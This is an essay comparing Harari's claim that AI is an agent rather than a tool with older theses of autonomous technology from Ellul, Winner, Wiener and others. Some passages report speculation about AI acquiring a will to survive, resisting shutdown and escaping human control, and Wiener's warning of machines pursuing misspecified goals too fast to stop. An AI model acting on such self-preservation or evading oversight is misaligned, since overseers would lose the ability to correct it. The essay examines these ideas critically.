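# Is AI an Autonomous Actor or a Tool? The Claim and Earlier Theses of Autonomous Technology

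## What is claimed when AI is called an agent and not a tool?

Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens* and *Nexus*, holds that artificial intelligence (AI) is an agent and not a tool. He means that some machines now make decisions and produce ideas without a human behind each one. The word "autonomous" is also used for an older claim, which concerns technology as a whole. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, and after him the American political theorist Langdon Winner, described technology as running beyond human control, and neither needed to assume that any machine had a will.

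### How Harari puts it

Harari was already making the claim a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In a podcast interview, Next Big Idea Club's *UNSTOPPABLE US*, he called AI the first technology that "can make decisions by itself and can therefore take power away from us". He said every earlier invention, from the stone knife to the atom bomb, had empowered people because people decided how to use it. At a London festival in September 2023, he called AI "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself", as Taylor (2023) reported in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*. He contrasted it with the atom bomb, saying that a human being, not the bomb, decided to destroy Hiroshima.

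By the end of 2024, Harari had expanded the formula and dropped the word "tool". *Humankind's Comparative Advantage* (Edwards, 2024) quotes him as saying that AI was the first technology able to "make decisions and create new ideas by itself". *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* (Gardels, 2024), an interview about *Nexus*, quotes him as saying that AI "is not a tool. It's an agent." Keio University's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025) records a similar statement from March 2025, in which he added that AI can invent new weapons and military strategies. At Davos in January 2026, he compared AI to a knife. The person holding an ordinary knife decides whether to use it for salad or murder, but AI, he said, is "a knife that can decide by itself" and can also invent new kinds of knives. The quotation comes from the transcript accompanying Digital Watch's *An Honest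 Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

Harari gave his clearest definitions to Jiménez Barca (2026) in July 2026, in *Yuval Noah Harari*. A tool is something in your hands over which you have full control. It may be very dangerous, but it makes no decisions. An agent is an entity that makes decisions. By these definitions, his 2023 phrase contradicts itself, because it describes AI as a tool that makes decisions. Harari has since changed his classification of AI as well as his wording. In 2023 he treated AI as a tool unlike the many before it, but since 2024 he has not counted it as a tool at all.

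### Four claims in one

The slogan combines four claims: AI makes decisions, AI creates ideas, no earlier technology did either, and human control is therefore at risk. Someone could accept any one and reject the rest.

Harari's examples of AI making decisions run from bank software that turns down a loan for reasons the staff cannot explain to a drone that picks which building to hit. His most detailed example, in the interview with Gardels, is social media. Companies gave their algorithms the task of increasing user engagement, or the time people spend on the site. Hatred, fear and greed turned out to hold attention, so the algorithms spread them, though nobody at the companies had asked for that. People set the goal, and the software found the means. Whether this counts as deciding "by itself" depends on whether the goal must also come from the machine. Defining an agent as an entity that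 makes decisions does not settle that question.

Harari does not mean that AI is conscious. At Davos he said that AIs have neither a body nor a mind, and that there is "zero evidence that AIs can feel anything". But in the same speech he said that AI agents can acquire "the will to survive". He therefore moves between a modest claim, that AI makes decisions such as choosing the next video in a feed, and a strong one, that it can acquire a will.

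Harari's standard example of AI creating new ideas is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the world Go champion in 2016, in his account by inventing a new way to play. He also expects AI to create financial devices that no human being can understand or regulate. In a podcast transcribed by The Singju Post, he offers an everyday test using a coffee machine. The machine is really an AI if it announces that it has invented a drink nobody ever thought of, named it "Bestpresso" and already prepared a cup. He adds that such a machine is by definition unpredictable. But if only machines that decide and invent count as AI, then "AI decides and invents" is true by definition, and the open question is which of the products now sold as AI qualify. Harari himself applies the term broadly, including to loan software and to the ranking algorithms of Facebook and YouTube, which he also calls extremely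 primitive.

The claim that no earlier technology made decisions covers all of history, so a single counterexample would refute it. In these interviews Harari contrasts AI with knives, printing presses, radios and atom bombs, all of which plainly leave the decision to somebody else. He does not mention thermostats or autopilots, which are harder cases. If what a loan-scoring program does is enough to count as deciding, older machines may have made decisions too. If deciding requires much more than that, some of Harari's own examples of AI may not qualify.

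The last claim, about control, depends on the inference marked by "therefore" in the 2022 version. The argument is that a tool adds to its holder's power because the holder makes the decisions, so a machine that makes decisions takes over some of that power. But people can hand over a decision without losing control of it. A manager who delegates a job can usually take it back, and the argument needs a reason why people could not do the same with AI.

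Harari gives two reasons to doubt that humans can control AI: its intelligence and our dependence on it. In October 2026 he told a London audience that neither history nor evolution offers a case of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one, giving the example that chickens do not control humans (The Nerve, *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI*, 2026). On dependence, he was responding to technology companies that say they could pull the plug on a dangerous system. He told Gardels that this works only for a small malfunction in one place. Once there are billions of AI "bureaucrats" in the world's hospitals, schools and armies, he argued, nobody can switch them all off, just as nobody could pull the plug on the Industrial Revolution.

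It is a good question, but it raises a problem for his thesis. Steam engines and coal mines made no decisions, so if people could not have stopped the Industrial Revolution, a technology can escape control without being an agent. In that case, this argument does not depend on agency.

However, he told Next Big Idea Club that he does not believe in technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. He said technology always leaves a spectrum of choices. In October 2026 he still thought that humans were in control and could stay in control if they made good decisions.

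### The reply that AI is a tool

*AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) contradicts Harari most directly. Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School and visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, called a version of the claim that he had made on television an erroneous but increasingly dominant way of thinking. She distinguishes three pictures of AI. In the first, where she places Harari, AI is a competitor that displaces human beings. In the second, it is a collaborator that shares agency with people. She defends the third, in which AI is an advanced tool that people use for their own purposes.

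She argues that agency requires forethought, intentionality, "self-reactiveness" (roughly, regulating one's own conduct as one acts) and "self-reflexivity" (the capacity to examine oneself). She wrote in August 2025 that machines are not currently capable of these. She also objects on political grounds that talk of AI as a competitor takes agency away from individuals and transfers it to machines or, more accurately, to the people who design and control them. She rejects the picture of AI as a collaborator too, because collaboration needs parties of similar status, capable of comparable intentions and of moral responsibility.

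Her argument affects Harari's claim less than the flat contradiction suggests, because the two define "agent" differently. A program that selects a target but cannot examine itself is an agent by his definition and not by hers, and both could describe it correctly. Her conditions help determine whether a machine is an agent in the way a person is, but not whether anyone will be able to stop it. His definition has the opposite weakness. It requires so little that an "agent" need not have its own purposes or bear responsibility, and those implications are much of what makes the word alarming.

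Margaryan also conflates what AI is with what it ought to be. Her statement that the tool "should remain firmly under human control" is a recommendation, not evidence that control will hold. She concedes part of the worry when she warns that people may become dependent on these tools and on the logic built into them.

Holtgrave (2025) raises a different objection, from the philosophy of art. *An Agent or a Tool?* argues that humans still do what they did before, only by different means, and that people credit AI with agency because they lack practical knowledge. On this view, someone who says "the AI made the picture" reveals more about their own grasp of the technique than about the machine. This explanation seems plausible for a newcomer to an image generator, but it is harder to apply to engineers who know a system well and still cannot predict what it will do.

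The Norwegian political scientist Øyvind Bosnes Engen argues in *Slutt å kalle KI et verktøy* (Stop calling AI a tool, 2026) that AI is neither a tool nor a full agent. He says a tool is predictable, and the quality of the work depends mainly on the user's skill. A fine guitar, for example, does not help someone who has never held one. With generative AI, anyone can get the same text or picture whatever their skill. He thinks practice in prompting does not make AI a tool, just as practice in writing specifications does not make an outside contractor one. But he also holds that AI has no agenda in the strict sense, because what looks like the computer's will is a product of probability calculations and data. Since users know neither the program nor the training data, though, AI might as well have an agenda for practical purposes.

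Some of the confusion arises because AI researchers and philosophers use the word "agent" differently. According to IVADO (2026), a Canadian AI research consortium that brought the two groups together on the subject, descriptions of artificial agents often don't assume subjectivity or robust moral responsibility, while philosophers typically understand agents as members of moral and political communities. In public debate, and sometimes in scientific debate, people shift from one usage to the other and begin to attribute "choices" and "intentions" to AI.

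### Three meanings of "autonomous"

"Autonomous" slides in the same manner, and it has three meanings that need separate names.

*Operational autonomy* is the ability of a machine to run without a human operator. A dishwasher has it because it runs unattended once the owner presses a button. Weber (2021), in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, lists washing cups among the many tasks that machines took over long ago and that people hardly notice any more. Operational autonomy implies nothing about goals, but a product is sometimes called an agent on this basis alone. The web-design magazine A List Apart counts a hammer as a tool because it occupies the user's hand and attention, and an ordinary internet search as a tool because the answer comes at once. It counts a saved search as an agent because the search keeps running while the user attends to something else and notifies the user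 when new results arrive.

*Artifact-level agency* is the pursuit of goals by a particular machine or program that selects its own actions. The standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes an example under "Prototypical Applications": an office delivery robot that carries parcels, mail and coffee, takes orders in natural language and makes reasonable choices about what to do when its goals conflict. If an urgent parcel and a cup of coffee are waiting at opposite ends of the corridor, the robot has to decide which to handle first, whereas a dishwasher never has to make such a choice. People still give the robot its orders, so artifact-level agency does not require the goals to originate in the machine.

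*System-level autonomy* is the condition in which technological development as a whole follows a course nobody chose or can redirect, although no single machine has goals. For example, someone may prefer not to own a smartphone but find that their bank, employer and children's school all assume they have one. The phones have no goals, and each institution had its own sensible reasons for switching to an app. Nobody decided that life without a phone should become difficult, and no office could reverse it.

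Any of these can occur without the others. The delivery robot may pursue its goals all day and still stop when somebody presses the red button. Harari's knife that decides is an example of artifact-level agency. Ellul and Winner wrote about system-level autonomy, and so, in effect, did Harari when he asked about pulling the plug on the Industrial Revolution. An argument that moves from software running unattended to humanity losing control uses all three meanings and has to justify each step separately.

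### Why the dispute matters

Whether AI is called an agent or a tool affects how much we can infer about it from earlier technologies. Sceptics of AI catastrophe often argue from a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. People feared many earlier technologies, they point out, and civilization survived them all. In 2023, as Taylor reported, Harari conceded that steam engines and aeroplanes had prompted similar warnings and that "in the end it was okay", but he answered that "in the end" is not good enough when societies needed a century or more of terrible mistakes to get industrialization right. His main reply is that the comparison fails. In a conversation published by The Nerve, he said that people who liken AI to earlier inventions usually do so to play down the danger, and that they overlook that AI acts, whereas a printing press or an atom bomb does not. If so,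 the record of past tools is weak evidence about agents. The sceptics can reply that this alarm is not new either. Ellul in the 1950s and Winner in the 1970s already called technology autonomous, and the sceptics can count the decades since then as part of their record.

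## What did Jacques Ellul mean by the autonomy of technique?

Ellul, a historian of law at the University of Bordeaux, set out his version of the older claim in *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954). Few people in France noticed it. The English translation, *The Technological Society* (1964), had more influence in the United States than the book had anywhere else, according to *Confronting the Technological Society* in The New Atlantis. Ellul had learned much of his sociology from Marx, but he thought technique, and no longer capital, explained modern society.

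Ellul defined technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency", at a given stage of development, in every field of human activity. The term refers to methods rather than machines, so it covers a filing system, an advertising campaign and a training schedule for runners as well as an assembly line.

A single technique is any consistent method of getting a result, such as striking a flint to make a spark, and people have always had some. *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (Heystee, 2023) explains that Ellul contrasted modern technique with that of traditional societies, where people used techniques in a few areas of life and left the rest to custom and impulse. They had few means of doing any one thing and made almost no attempt to perfect them. Methods also stayed local, because communities were closed and ideas travelled slowly. People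 could therefore fit their techniques to the life they already led.

In Ellul's account, this relation reversed around the end of the eighteenth century, when five conditions coincided: long technical experience, a growing population, a suitable economy, a society loose enough to reorganize, and a clear intention to exploit technical possibilities. He considered the coincidence an accident, but thought its result could now sustain itself.

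### Six characteristics

Ellul discusses only briefly two features of modern technique that he considers obvious, its rationality and its artificiality. He then describes six others, which build on one another.

The first idea is *automatism*. When people compare methods by calculation, they adopt the most efficient one without having to decide, just as they don't decide whether four is greater than three.

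Automatism leads to *self-augmentation*. When a method succeeds, people have a reason to apply it more widely, and each application raises problems that only more technique can solve. Elwell (2026), in *Technique and Control*, gives the example of the car, which brought pollution, congestion and urban sprawl, and so created a demand for inventions to deal with them. Because one invention tends to cause problems in several fields, the growth of technique accelerates, although particular fields sometimes stall. People still do the inventing, but Ellul holds that the existing state of technique determines what they will invent next, which makes the individual inventor an incidental cause.

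If a solution in one field creates the next problem in another, the separate techniques form a whole. Ellul called this *unicité* (unity), which his translator rendered as "monism". It implies that nobody can keep the good parts of technique and discard the bad ones. Ellul rejects the usual objection that a method is neutral and everything depends on its use, because he holds that a technique already is a way of using something. Driving to work is a technique, for example, and a driver who runs over a neighbour is no longer practising it.

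Ellul's best-known example of unity is nuclear energy. He argues that we could not have had nuclear power stations without the bomb, because atomic research had to solve the technical problems of a bomb before those of industrial power. The history supports this less than he thought. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, two and a half years before the first bomb test, and reactors made the plutonium for that test. Power stations did come after the bomb, but the Second World War was a major reason for that order.

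Ellul uses the *linking of techniques* to explain how the whole came about. More productive machines required new commercial methods to sell what they made. Mass production and consumption brought people into cities, which then required urban planning, as well as mass amusement to make city life bearable. Keeping production and consumption in balance required economic management and a school system that trained workers. In Ellul's example of the police, their methods depend on those of propaganda, administration and economics. An economy organized around rising productivity cannot tolerate people who consume and produce nothing, so the police must find ways of putting them to work. On this account, anyone trying to reform policing would also have to address economic policy.

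Linked techniques spread, and Ellul calls the result *universalism*. They spread around the world, so ships, ports and railways everywhere meet much the same standards. They also spread into every activity, even art, since artists depend on methods of finance and distribution. He says technique used to be one part of a civilization and has now taken over the whole of it.

*Autonomy* is the last step in Ellul's series. If the choice of methods is automatic, technique's growth feeds on itself, no part of it can be removed and no area of life lies outside it, then no one has a position from which to steer it. Heystee points out that Ellul makes little effort to prove autonomy separately and treats it as evident from what he has already described. His conclusion is therefore only as strong as the five steps before it.

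### Two senses of autonomy

Ellul claims that technique is independent of economics and politics. It develops according to its own internal necessities and causes economic and political change. He saw the move to the cities as more fundamentally an answer to a technical problem, how to distribute and consume all the goods that factories produced, than a result of factory owners' desire to get rich. The New Atlantis calls automation perhaps his clearest example. Ellul argues that industry and the armed forces adopted it because it had become possible, and that the apparent economic or political reasons came afterward.

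He also claims that technique is independent of morality. In his view, people judge technical questions by technical criteria, and moral objections do not count. Ellul goes further than the familiar claim that technology is not neutral, because he thinks technique has become the source of a new morality in which whatever is efficient is right.

Ellul's claims about morality and economics need different evidence. A company that ignores every ethical objection to make money supports the claim about morality, but it counts against the claim about economics because profit is its motive. Both claims concern system-level autonomy, and Ellul would have made them even if computers did not exist.

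### What remains of choice

Ellul denies that engineers who compare designs or ministers who sign orders are really choosing. In the passage reproduced in No Tech Magazine's *Characteristics of Modern Technique (1)* (2010), he describes the human being as a device for recording the results of various techniques, who can decide only for the most efficient one. "A machine could effect the same operation," he writes. For Ellul, a real choice would draw on complex and in some way human motives. People can still prefer a slower method for their own reasons, but he doesn't count that as technical activity, and he expects such decisions to become rarer and matter less.

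Harari worries about the moment when a decision passes from a person to a program. Ellul's remark about the machine implies that little is lost at that moment, because the person was already doing a machine's work. If a bank clerk only looks up each applicant in a scoring table and reads off the verdict, replacing the clerk with software changes almost nothing for the applicant. More is lost if the clerk sometimes overrules the table, for example for a customer of twenty years. How much people lose by handing over decisions therefore depends on how many clerks used such discretion, which Ellul does not estimate.

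### The restatement of 1977

Ellul returned to the subject in *The Technological System* (Ellul, 1980), which appeared in French in 1977. The English translation mostly has "technology" where he meant technique. He says that the stage of the "technological society" has passed and that technology has now become a system. Autonomy, which came last in his 1954 list of characteristics, now comes first, and Elwell quotes him as calling it "the very condition of technological development". But in the earlier book, the self-sustaining growth of technique was part of the evidence for autonomy. If autonomy also makes that growth possible, Ellul can no longer use the growth to prove it. He can plausibly say that the two reinforce each other, but then he needs some independent reason to believe in either.

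In his later book, *The Technological System*, Ellul also corrects readers who had taken autonomy to be absolute. He compares technology to a sovereign state, which cannot do whatever it pleases because it has to deal with other states, but is still more independent than a colony. Political decisions and economic crises can hold technology back, and a government can even halt it. But he maintains that a government cannot win in the end, and that a policy that goes against the logic of the system will ruin the politicians who adopt it. He concedes more on economics, allowing that economic growth shapes technology as much as technology shapes growth. That is hard to reconcile with his 1954 book, in which technique was the prime mover of everything else.

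Ellul cites the copper deposits at Cuajone in Peru to show that politics depends on technology. In 1968 Peru asked the Soviet Union for help in mining them. The Soviet experts reported that only the United States had the technology, and they advised Peru to give the work to the Americans. The story shows that ideology cannot replace a missing technique. But Ellul himself says that countries in this position can either turn to a technically advanced power or leave their riches in the ground. The second option may be costly, but it was open to Peru, and choosing it would have been a political decision.

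Ellul explains more fully here that people cannot simply refuse a technology they dislike, because each new technology fills a gap in an existing system that has already fixed its function. People debate the contraceptive pill, the car or video as if each arrived alone and they could accept or refuse it, but Ellul says "this choice is never offered".

Ellul's main example is the computer. He argues that its real role is to connect the other technological subsystems, and he compares computers as a whole, with many caveats, to a nervous system. Because no human ever did that job, he does not see people and computers as rivals. He dismisses robot servants, robot rebels and computers that replace humanity as fantasies of people who know nothing about computers and think of them in human terms. He sees the danger in the connected system, which operates independently of people even though people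 program each machine in it. Ellul had thus considered something close to the idea of the machine as agent, and he thought it a distraction.

### Is technique a thing?

Ellul writes that technique "tolerates no judgment from without", as if it were a person. In a discussion of an essay by Ellul at a 1962 conference in Santa Barbara, the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of the essay but complained that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster". Philosophers call this fault reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing that exists and acts.

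Heystee replies that when Ellul writes as if technique acts, it is a manner of speaking. Technique exists only where people practise it or machines carry it out, and most of Ellul's sentences can be rewritten as sentences about people performing technical operations. Ellul likewise calls technology a concept he has abstracted from a tangle of economic and political facts, and he warns against treating it as a self-sufficient entity. In his foreword to the earlier book, he says he is describing a collective reality that does not depend on what any individual does or thinks.

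This position is defensible. People acting together can produce a situation that none of them can change alone, even though the situation has no will of its own. In a traffic jam, for example, every driver has a reason to be on the road and none of them wants the jam, but one driver turning back does not clear it.

Anyone can explain how drivers produce a traffic jam, however. Ellul needs a similar explanation of why so many people settle on the efficient method, and the likeliest one conflicts with his theory. Heystee observes that those who apply technique win wars and make more goods. Presumably, then, those who decline to apply it lose to those who do. But this rivalry between states and between firms is political and economic, and Ellul said that politics and economics do not determine technique. Elwell similarly finds that Ellul plays down the historical role of governments and businesses.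 He points out that the Allies' need for artillery calculations drove the early development of the computer and that the US Department of Defense created the network from which the internet grew. Langdon Winner later tried to supply the mechanism missing from Ellul's account.

### Efficient at what?

Nikoletos (2024), in *Cornelius Castoriadis and Jacques Ellul on the dilemmas of technical autonomy*, identifies efficiency as the central principle of Ellul's analysis. Efficiency relates what one gets to what one puts in, and somebody has to decide what counts as either. Four is greater than three because both numbers lie on one scale, but if one bridge design is cheaper and another is safer, arithmetic can't rank them until somebody decides how much money a given amount of safety is worth. That decision is the kind of choice that Ellul says has disappeared.

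This seems to be the most serious objection to automatism, and it also affects the other characteristics, which build on automatism. Ellul replies in the last chapter of *The Technological Society* (1964) that the aims of technology were clear enough a century and a half before but have gradually faded from view as the means have multiplied. When technicians look for new aims, they look for ones they can calculate and leave out whatever does not fit into mathematics. So somebody does set the scale, but only from among the things that instruments and statistics can measure.

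The New Atlantis illustrates this with standardized testing in American schools. Once the tests are in place, teachers and officials concentrate on raising scores and stop asking what education is for. The pattern is familiar, but legislators chose those tests and could replace or abolish them. The example shows how easily people forget that they made a choice, which is a weaker conclusion than Ellul's, though perhaps a more useful one.

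### Could any fact refute the thesis?

One sociologist who reviewed *The Technological Society* wrote that nobody could falsify its thesis, because it was largely true by definition. If a manager adopts the most efficient method, Ellul calls this automatism. If the manager adopts another, the choice was not technical and does not count against the thesis. When workers go to the cinema in the evening to escape their work, Ellul classes amusement among the techniques that adapt them to it. A government that defies technical logic and prospers does not refute him either, because he predicts its ruin without setting a date. The philosopher Albert Borgmann objected in 1984 that Ellul used technology to explain everything without explaining technology itself.

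The New Atlantis offers several defences. One is that the concept of technique works like a map, which leaves out most of the landscape to show how the rest connects. Another is that Ellul exaggerated on purpose; his translator, John Wilkinson, held that he reduced everything to absurdity for the sake of clarity. Ellul also wrote theological books about freedom and hope, which he meant as a counterpoint to the sociological ones, though he complained that nobody read them that way. These defences make him a less gloomy writer than his reputation suggests, but they do not answer the reviewer, because a map can be found to be wrong and a deliberate exaggeration is not meant to be accurate.

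Ellul defends himself better in his foreword, where he calls his account an extrapolation that events may prove false and that assumes people do not pull themselves together. But he opens the last chapter by saying that it is "vanity to pretend" technique "can be checked or guided". The New Atlantis suggests that the book's worst weakness may be that it is hard to tell whether he is reporting what he sees or projecting where it leads. In later essays he called for an "ethics of nonpower", under which people would agree not to do everything they are capable of. He could hardly have recommended that if he had thought refusal impossible.

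The comparison with the sovereign state can still yield a testable claim, that a society which rejects a more efficient technique will, within a stated number of years, either adopt it or suffer serious losses to societies that did. Historians could check this if they fixed the period and chose the cases before looking at the results. A country that held out for generations without serious losses would count against Ellul, and he could not answer that its refusal had not been a technical act.

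## Who else in the mid-twentieth century thought technology had outrun human understanding and control?

Like Ellul, many writers of very different politics argued in the twenty-five years after the Second World War that technology had outrun the people who made it, though they disagreed about what people had lost. Nearly all of them wrote about technology or industrial society as a whole. The exception was the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who made the claim about particular machines.

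### Two forerunners

In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx described the factory as a huge automaton with a self-acting engine, and the worker as its "mere living appendage". Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, finds in Marx the first coherent theory of technology out of control, based on the idea of alienated labour. For Marx, people develop their abilities by working on the world with tools. In a capitalist factory they put that effort into products and machines that belong to somebody else, so the harder they work, the more they strengthen the power that confronts them. Marx still thought the factory had a master, the capitalist, and that a revolution could take the machinery away from him. Winner points out that Ellul and Marcuse later followed much of this analysis but thought the system could run without the master.

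Samuel Butler, an English writer, applied Darwin's theory of evolution to machines in an 1863 newspaper letter and again in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). He argued that machines improve much faster than animals. They need people to reproduce, just as red clover needs bees to carry its pollen, and people help them by copying the useful machines and scrapping the rest. Butler thought that each improvement benefits its owner, but that as improvements accumulate, people end up spending their lives tending machines they cannot live without. In the novel, this argument persuades the Erewhonians to destroy every invention of the previous 271 years.

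Butler was at least half joking, and his analogy is weak because humans do the selecting. A machine that harms its owner should therefore die out, unless the harm comes slowly or falls on somebody else. Winner objects more generally to evolutionary theories of technology. He says they start from categories that leave no room for human choice, so the conclusion that human choice has disappeared is circular.

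### Making without understanding

By the 1940s some writers doubted that people could still understand what they had built. Winner quotes the poet Paul Valéry, who wrote in 1944 that our means of action had far outstripped our means of understanding. He also quotes H. G. Wells, who had spent decades designing better futures but concluded in his last book (1945) that the human mind could no longer deal with the environment it had created.

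In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (The Obsolescence of Human Beings, 1956), the German philosopher Günther Anders argued that people can make almost anything but can imagine, feel and take responsibility for much less. He called this the Promethean gap. A person can grieve for one victim and perhaps picture ten, but when a bomber crew kills a hundred thousand people, nobody feels a hundred thousand times the horror. Anders argued that conscience fails where the stakes are highest because it depends on imagination, and he recommended deliberate exercises to stretch the imagination. His argument is about understanding rather than control. A president who orders a nuclear strike may control the weapon perfectly and still, in Anders's sense, not understand what he is doing.

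Hannah Arendt argued in *The Human Condition* (1958) that scientists had begun to start processes in nature that would not otherwise occur on earth, and whose results nobody could foresee or undo. She based this on a distinction between making and acting. A carpenter who makes a table knows when the job is finished and can break the table up. Someone who acts among other people, for example by starting a revolt, begins a process that nobody can predict or reverse. Promises and forgiveness make this bearable in human affairs, but Arendt thought neither remedy works for processes started in nature. She added that scientists could express their results in formulas and prove them with working technology, but could no longer explain them in ordinary speech. If that continued, she thought, people would need machines to do their thinking for them.

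Nuclear physics, the obvious example, supports half of this claim. The chain reaction in a reactor is foreseeable, since engineers predict and stop it every day, but nobody can retrieve the fallout from a bomb test.

### Nobody in command

Martin Heidegger went further than either of them. In *Discourse on Thinking*, which Winner quotes, he said technological advance "will move faster and faster and can never be stopped". He explains why in his 1954 essay "The Question Concerning Technology". He accepts that technology is a means to human ends, but thinks this misses what is distinctive about modern technology, which is a way of seeing everything as stock to be ordered and used. The Rhine, for example, becomes a supplier of water pressure to a power station. In his view, people did not choose this outlook, because it determines what they see as a choice. Trying to get technology under control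 is still part of the outlook, because it treats technology as one more resource to manage.

Heystee points out that Heidegger, unlike Ellul, saw modern technique as a destiny thousands of years old. It is hard to think of evidence against a destiny. Also, a government that bans a weapon controls it, whatever its ministers' outlook.

The physicist Werner Heisenberg gave a plainer reason in *Physics and Philosophy* (1958). Science combined with engineering made some nations much stronger than others, so the rest had to take it up too, even if their traditions did not incline them to it. Heisenberg concluded that the process had gone "far beyond any control through human forces". Ellul's account lacks this mechanism of national rivalry. Rivalry also makes the loss of control less final, since rival states can sometimes negotiate a way out.

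In *The New Industrial State* (1967), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith traced the problem to the large corporation. Ford brought its first car to market within months of the company's founding in 1903, but it needed three and a half years to prepare the Mustang of 1964. He argued that a company that commits so much money so early cannot leave sales to chance, so it plans, and uses advertising to bring customers' wishes into line with the plan. This requires the knowledge of engineers, lawyers and marketing staff, so committees of these specialists make the real decisions, which shareholders and even chief executives mostly ratify. Galbraith warned that people were becoming "the servants in thought, as in action, of the machine", by which he meant this industrial system. He believed that politics and the universities could still make it serve other aims. Corporate planning also sometimes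 failed, as when customers rejected Ford's heavily advertised Edsel a few years before the Mustang.

People who held power can use the idea of runaway technology to excuse what they did. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, used it in his memoirs as a partial excuse for the regime's crimes. Winner rejects the excuse but finds it telling that European and American readers accepted it so willingly. Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending, thought such theories self-defeating. "Men may be captives," he wrote, "but only of other men." His view recalls Marx's master and fits weapons programmes well, because they have budgets and officials who sign for them. It fits Heisenberg's case less well, because there each government decides for itself and none decides the overall result.

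### The wrong purposes

Lewis Mumford, an American historian of cities and technology, traced the problem back about five thousand years. In *The Myth of the Machine* (1967 and 1970), he argued that the first great machine was made of people. The kings of Egypt trained huge numbers of labourers to work as specialized, replaceable parts, used scribes and overseers to pass down orders, and built the pyramids with very little equipment. Mumford called this arrangement the megamachine. It served the king's power and cult, with no regard for the labourers' own purposes. He thought modern states had rebuilt it with computers and nuclear weapons and kept people cooperating by giving them a share of the goods.

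The megamachine consists of people, so they can withdraw from it. Mumford wanted to return to an older tradition of technology based on "an earth-centered, organic, and human model" (quoted in Winner). He thought this would take something like a spontaneous religious conversion.

Herbert Marcuse, a Marxist philosopher who had left Germany for the United States, argued in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) that workers no longer seemed interested in revolution because industry had satisfied them. In his view, industry produced both the goods and the desire for them, and a worker who watched the same television programmes as his boss stopped noticing that their interests conflicted. Political questions turned into technical questions about how to produce more, and anyone who asked whether the product was worth having sounded irrational.

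Marcuse called the needs that keep people in this condition "false". He held that individuals must judge for themselves which needs are false, but only once they are free to do so, and that they were not free yet. By this reasoning, people's contentment could not count as evidence against his view, however content they were.

### Wiener's learning machines

Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1949, in a passage Heystee quotes, he warned that the genie would not willingly go back into the bottle. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) set out the argument in full. It began by rejecting the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody has put in, which goes back to Ada Lovelace in the 1840s.

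Wiener's evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts). A simple game-playing program gives fixed numerical weights to features of a position, such as pieces gained and freedom to move, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program periodically reviews its past games, calculates which weights would have corresponded best to winning, and plays on with those. Wiener wrote that after ten to twenty hours of this, such machines could beat the person who had programmed them. He concluded that they "escape from the completely effective control" of their maker.

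A programmer who loses every game to a computer can still turn it off, so losing does not show a loss of control. Wiener's better argument is that being able to turn a machine off may not help. People control a machine through feedback, by seeing what it does, understanding it and correcting it. If it acts faster than they can follow, their criticism may come too late to matter, and they may have a working switch but not know when to use it. Wiener compares this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but give no sense of where the limbs are, so the patient falls over.

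Wiener warned that a machine might pursue the wrong goal too fast for people to stop it. His example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It makes bottles nobody will buy, and the owner may go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He was more worried about war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so the military would have to use war games. If the scoring rules left out something the country cared about, the machine might choose a strategy that counted as a win but destroyed the country. Where we can't interfere in time, he wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

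Wiener's argument requires a machine that has a badly written goal and is also too fast to follow. If the machine is slow and easy to follow, somebody will notice the bad goal and correct it, and if a fast machine has the right goal, there is nothing to correct. Neither condition involves a will. But Wiener also compares machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both intelligent and obedient, and says that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. This second argument comes much closer to predicting that machines will disobey, but he supports it with little more than an analogy to clever Greek slaves in Roman households.

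### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the best-known checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage. A machine "is not a genie", Samuel wrote. He argued that it has no will and, apart from occasional malfunctions, puts out only what was put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he argued, must either believe in magic or regard human will as an illusion too.

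*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports Samuel's explanation of how his own checkers program beat him. Checkers allows about 10⁴⁰ possible choices, far too many to search, so Samuel wrote one routine that remembered past positions and how they turned out, and another that improved the way the program appraised a position. He said the program used no technique unknown to people, but had a perfect memory and could do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a man years.

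Samuel's refutation works against Wiener's comparison of machines to slaves, but much less well against his example of the bottle factory, whose program also has no will and follows its instructions exactly. Samuel says the machine's intentions are those the programmer specified, but Wiener's complaint is that people specify something other than what they want. Samuel's account of his own defeats also supports one of Wiener's premises, because if the analysis would take a person years, no one can check it before the machine moves.

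Burck mentions two other writers, David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who also worried that military computers might leave the officers nominally in charge no time to decide anything. Burck was not much alarmed, partly because he thought a business that left its judgment to a machine would lose to smarter competitors. Competition could also have the opposite effect, as it does in Heisenberg's account, if the firm or army that waits for a human decision loses.

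Samuel admitted one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently of people. He thought it about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck adds an estimate that such a machine would cost over a quintillion dollars. But his figures are 10 billion nerve cells at five cents each and an average of 100 connections per cell at a cent each, which come to about $10.5 billion. The price was therefore a much weaker obstacle than his readers would have thought.

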